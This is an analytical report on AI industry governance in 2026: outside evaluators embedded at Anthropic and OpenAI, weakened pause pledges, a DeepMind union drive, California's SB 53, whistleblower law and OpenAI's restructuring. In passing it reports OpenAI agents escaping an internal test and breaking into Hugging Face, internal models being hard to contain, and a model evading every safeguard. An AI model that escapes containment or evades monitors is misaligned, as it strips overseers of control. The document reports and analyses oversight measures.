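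Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, thinks the industry shouldn't set the pace of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. A general slowdown suits the leader because it preserves the lead. But that advantage doesn't explain why Anthropic let evaluators in before anyone else had agreed to.

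### What "employee-like access" turned out to mean

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face incident. The six team members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, and METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

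OpenAI took a month longer and offered less. In October, Korbak and his two dismissed colleagues had warned that the company might use their firing to justify giving auditors "much more limited access and scope". On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

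Each organization sees what its assignment requires, which can include unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI has to approve those employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

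Suppose an approved engineer tells an Apollo assessor that a safety monitor was switched off for two days in October. Apollo can't publish this unless it finds independent proof, perhaps in the monitoring records, or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable.

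These terms are much better than nothing, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its own limits as essential. But they don't give assessors the access an employee has. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR in response that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

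In November, Amodei turned to legislation, calling for laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also wants the laws to limit how fast companies may use each new model to build the next, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model joins that work. He still opposes a pause because he considers it infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply.

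| Step | Status in early December 2026 | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Done, and mostly over | The break-ins |
| Faster monitoring of agents | Both companies say they have built it | The break-ins |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | At work since October | The break-ins and faster AI progress, by Amodei's account |
| Outside evaluators at OpenAI | Agreements signed, with less access than Altman promised | Anthropic's example, after the break-ins |
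| International tools for pacing, the letter's request | Steps toward a US–China incident hotline, but no means of slowing down | Governments' own talks, perhaps helped by the letter |
| Laws on pacing | Proposed | Company leaders, using the letter's vocabulary |

### How well companies keep voluntary pledges

Companies' earlier promises give some idea of what to expect from these. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting their limitations. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had done what each question described.

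The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13, though Apple had had only five months. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, had the six highest scores. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

The scores measure disclosure better than conduct. A company that protects its weights well but has good reason to keep the details secret might score zero, while a persuasive web page might earn another company a higher score than it deserves. Wang and colleagues also excluded leaks and press reports so that companies would control their own scores, which seems fair to the companies but leaves out much of what employees reveal. OpenAI's first place covers the period in which it dissolved the Superalignment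 team, and the missing computing power became known through former staff who spoke to reporters, not through the company's website.

The study can't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did, as many would have tested their models anyway. It recommends that future pledges specify what counts as fulfilling them and that companies report publicly on their compliance, for instance after six months. Embedded evaluators could supply some of the evidence of compliance if their contracts let them publish it.

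For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that these three companies and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds.

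The institute campaigns for strong action against AI risk and its reviewers mostly share its concerns, so a less worried panel might have given higher grades. Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade, complained that the method penalizes companies that publish their models for others to adapt. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

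The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company promised to halt if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to stop even if its competitors don't. One defense of the change is that early supporters of such policies hoped governments would adopt them as a minimum for regulation, and never expected them to produce a long voluntary pause. The public also learns more from the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes, with outside reviews by METR, than it did from the promise to halt.

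Senior leaders made the change, and Kaplan defended it by pointing to the competition. Five months later, he and more than 500 Anthropic employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which rests on the same argument, that no company can slow down alone. Signers who believe this will find it hard to demand that their own company do so. Employees at the other three companies could use the argument too, but so could their managers. By asking for coordination, staff may have made it easier for each employer to drop a promise it had made on its own.

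Now that Anthropic has dropped the halt, evaluators can also achieve less. If METR found next spring that an unreleased model could evade every safeguard Anthropic has, the original policy would have required the company to stop until its safeguards were adequate. Now METR can publish a warning, and Anthropic's leaders can weigh it against what their rivals are doing.

### Employees who doubt that their models can be released

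In November, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

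Mills relied on anonymous sources, and the views of more than two dozen people don't show what thousands of their colleagues think. But their concerns fit what the companies disclosed that summer, and almost no one except employees has used these models. Without employees' accounts, outsiders would have to wait for the evaluators' reports, which cover only selected models and questions.

Keeping a model internal might protect the public from criminals who would misuse it, but it wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. Anthropic similarly said in its response to Mills that a model isn't safe just because the company hasn't released it, and that it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases. Neither response commits the company to withholding a particular model or gives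 the worried employees any say in the decision.

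## Can unions and laws hold a company to its promise?

Executives can withdraw most of the promises they make to staff because nobody else has the power to enforce them. A recognized union, a regulator or a state attorney general sometimes has that power, but on fewer issues than employees usually want. British law compels an employer to bargain with a union only over pay, hours and holidays. California's law on the most capable AI models mainly makes developers follow safety plans they write themselves. Outsiders have had the most power over OpenAI, because in 2025 it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to block its restructuring.

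### The union drive at DeepMind

The union drive at DeepMind's London office began after Google deleted its weapons pledge in February 2025. In early May 2026, a week after Google signed its classified Pentagon contract, 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union members who voted there backed a bid for recognition. Only union members voted, not the whole staff (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The union and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognize them jointly. Google refused but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service (Communication Workers Union, 2026, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*).

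The organizers want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body, and let employees refuse projects on moral grounds. Gizmodo also lists stronger whistleblower protection among the demands, and a DeepMind employee writing for ZNetwork includes assurances about layoffs caused by automation.

The talks failed. On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a tribunal that can order an employer to recognize a union. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union complained that Google's labor relations staff had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", according to *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a WIRED report. Google says it acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

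Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. Bot Mutiny gives about 1,000, in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the London office. The two sides must agree on which jobs count, or the committee will decide. Under the official guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, the committee can accept the application only if at least 10% of that group belong to the unions. If more than half do, the committee will normally order recognition without a vote. Otherwise it holds a ballot, and the unions need a majority of those voting.

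That last rule is new and helps the unions. If the group has 1,200 people and half of them vote, the unions win with 301 votes. Before the Employment Rights Act 2025 changed the law, they would also have needed the support of 40 percent of the whole group, or 480 people.

Steinhorn wrote on December 1 that a vote was coming soon, but nobody had reported a result by December 5. A vote before late December would be unusually fast. The committee has ten working days to decide whether to accept an application, and once it announces a ballot, the unions have another ten to call it off. If the unions lose, they can't apply again for the same group for three years.

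Google is letting a rival union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices under a new legal right of access, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). If two unions each have a tenth of the same staff as members and both apply before the committee has accepted either application, it must reject both. There is no sign that Prospect plans to apply.

### Pay, hours and holidays

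A union win in the ballot would not oblige Google to bargain over its work with the Pentagon. Compulsory bargaining covers pay, hours and holidays, plus anything else the two sides agree to include. *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026) reports that Google described the request it turned down in May as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday". The unions use the same words in Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*. Management has told organizers that they can't negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on, which is right if it means that Google has no duty to negotiate over them.

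If the two sides can't agree on how to bargain, the committee sets a method that the courts can enforce. A company that ignored a court order to follow that method would be in contempt of court. This is a stronger remedy than Google's staff had for enforcing the 2018 principles, but while a judge could make Google attend meetings and answer proposals, the judge couldn't make it accept them.

A collective agreement that covered ethics might still be unenforceable, because British courts presume that such an agreement is not a legally binding contract unless it is in writing and states that it is. Its terms are easier to enforce once they become part of each employee's own contract, and a right to refuse work is well suited to this. An invented clause might read: "An employee may decline in writing to work on a system that selects human targets, and the company must offer another project at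 the same grade and pay within 30 days." Each employee could check whether Google complied and sue if it did not, and Google would find it hard to withdraw the right without the employee's consent.

A British abortion case shows how narrowly courts can read such a clause. The Abortion Act 1967 lets staff with a conscientious objection refuse to participate in abortions. Two Catholic midwives who ran a labor ward in Glasgow argued that this let them refuse to supervise colleagues who took part. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against them because it read "participate" to mean hands-on work. Much of DeepMind's work is even further removed from its eventual use. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reading images may have improved a targeting system without ever working on one, so the clause would have to cover general-purpose models explicitly.

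A right to refuse also stops a project only if enough people use it. If a project has twelve engineers and needs eight, five must refuse to halt the work, and then only until Google finds replacements. The clause would make refusing much less risky for each engineer, which should make it more likely that five refuse.

### Bargaining with a strike

Google's duty to bargain is limited, but its staff could still try to make it agree to more. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned over military contracts, told Steinhorn, "They cannot afford strikes," because systems like Gemini need continuous maintenance. Nolan reports that the union has talked of "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

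British law protects strike organizers from being sued only if the strike is part of a trade dispute, which must mainly concern matters such as employment terms, duties or discipline. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa because of apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked the action because the dispute was political. But Lord Denning, the senior judge, suggested that the dispute might have qualified as a trade dispute if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

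A strike to end Google's Pentagon contract looks much like the one the court blocked. A strike for the right to decline military projects looks more like Denning's alternative, though a court might block it too. In 1982 Lord Cross, a judge in the House of Lords, warned that a union can't turn a dispute unrelated to employment terms into a trade dispute by demanding that the employer write the issue into employment contracts. DeepMind's organizers could answer that their dispute is about their own daily work.

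### American employers and product decisions

US law is broader than Britain's on paper. Employers must bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court decided how far that duty reaches into business decisions. The company, which cleaned nursing homes, dropped one in Brooklyn over a fee dispute and laid off its workers there shortly after they had voted for a union. The Court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects on the workers, but not over the decision to drop the customer.

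The justices also gave "product type and design" as an example of a decision too remote from employment to require bargaining. A union at OpenAI therefore probably couldn't force the company to negotiate over whether to sell to the Pentagon or release a model. It could raise the subject, but it couldn't lawfully hold up an agreement over it. It would have a better case for bargaining over whether managers may discipline an engineer who declines a military assignment, since discipline and work rules are ordinary terms of employment.

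The DeepMind union could still make gains. Google can agree to bargain over anything and has reason to keep these employees happy. Steinhorn reports that attrition worries the company so much that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years. One researcher told Nolan that a role in ethics review or deployment decisions, or a seat on Alphabet's board, could restore the leverage staff have lost. Recognition would also give the union a legal right to consultation over mass layoffs and to information it needs for bargaining. The right to information excludes anything that would harm national security, so it would not give the union access to Google's classified contract.

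A union would also have to represent employees who support military work. Some of them will vote in the ballot, and a bargaining team that ignored them would lose support. This makes a union slower to act than a petition group, but better able to answer the charge that a vocal minority is dictating policy.

### Making a developer follow its own safety plan

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with an extremely large amount of computing power. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its framework or makes materially misleading statements about following it can be penalized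 up to $1 million per violation, but only the state attorney general can sue.

This turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. If a developer wrote into its framework that a fifth of its computing power would go to safety research, as OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023, it would have to deliver the computing power or publicly amend the framework.

However, a company can amend its framework without anyone's permission. It only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, so SB 53 would not stop a developer from deleting a promise to halt. The promise may not even be in the legal document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

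The legislature dropped an earlier requirement for independent audits, so the attorney general will depend heavily on reports from the companies and their staff. Short and Toffel's study found that polluting facilities policed themselves better under regular inspection, which suggests that dropping the audits is a serious loss. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small, at 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

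SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters to staff who doubt that their strongest systems are safe to release. Large developers must address the risk that such a model will evade human oversight, and must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. But the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it does not help employees who object to the Pentagon contracts.

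The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, so a company that faithfully followed its own inadequate plan could still break the law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Its duties apply to models put on the European market, so they may not cover a model used only inside the company.

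### Who may report a broken promise

All of these laws depend on someone inside the company noticing a breach and daring to report it.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
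| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they may tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers and internal investigators | Internal channels, public authorities and, under strict conditions, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and supervisors |
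| Status | In force since January 2026 | Has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | A bill since May 2025 |

California's special protection leaves out most engineers, but the state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute to the government. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its published framework breaches a statute, so the general law now protects engineers outside the safety team who report it. Before 2026, they would have been reporting a broken corporate promise, which is not illegal in itself.

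Neither law clearly protects an employee who goes to a reporter or an outside evaluator. METR, the evaluator at the center of Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI, is not on SB 53's list of recipients. The EU directive comes closest to the fourth demand in the "Right to Warn" letter because it protects people who go public after the authorities fail to act or when the danger is imminent. It does not cover DeepMind's London staff, since Britain has left the EU.

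Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. It would let employees who suffer retaliation complain to the Labor Department and then sue, and employers could not make them waive these rights. Employees could report a serious danger even if it broke no law, which matters because there are few federal rules on AI. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

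### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later put its business into a company that the nonprofit controlled. The company capped investors' profits, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would receive shares but give up control.

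Elon Musk, a co-founder, was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. On April 11, 2025, twelve former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, filed a brief in his case. They argued that ending the nonprofit's control would violate the mission, and said OpenAI had used that control to recruit and reassure staff. Less than two weeks later, about 30 people, including former employees, law professors and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter, "Not For Private Gain", asking the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, to stop the plan.

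On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The company completed its restructuring on October 28, after agreeing on conditions with both attorneys general.

| Issue | Before | The December 2024 plan | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit | The nonprofit would give it up | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Mission and profit | Mission first in everything | The company would balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security, balance elsewhere |
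| Investors' profits | Capped | No cap | No cap, and the nonprofit holds about 26 percent of the shares |
| Stopping a release | The nonprofit's board, through its control | No stated power for the nonprofit | A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release |

The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, and the nonprofit had a year to appoint at least one other director who is not on that board. The company must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes in its governance.

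The former employees' influence on these terms is unclear. OpenAI attributed its May decision to discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, and did not mention the former employees. Delaware's attorney general had been reviewing the plan since 2024, a coalition of California charities had asked the state to intervene, and Musk's lawsuit was moving toward trial. The attorneys general also had unusual leverage, because SoftBank could cut its investment sharply if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025.

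Most of the pressure on OpenAI therefore came from public officials with the power to sue, and former staff probably strengthened their case. Charities and law professors could argue about what OpenAI's founding documents meant, but former employees could testify that the company had told its staff to take them seriously. At least some of them could speak freely only because OpenAI had dropped its nondisparagement clauses in 2024, a concession that did the company little harm that year but more in 2025. Current employees, many of whom held shares whose profit cap would be removed, ran no comparable public campaign.

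The outcome fell well short of what the critics wanted. The cap is gone, and the mission now takes priority only in decisions about safety and security, so its influence depends heavily on which decisions OpenAI puts in that category. The two boards also shared most of their members at first, which makes it less likely that one will overrule the other.

Still, the power to halt a release is fairly enforceable. Executives can't abolish it by editing a web page, and the attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement. Employees can't go to court themselves, but they can write to the attorneys general or to the safety committee, as Korbak and his two colleagues did after OpenAI dismissed them, and hope that someone acts. Both attorneys general are elected, so their successors may care less about the agreement than those who negotiated it.
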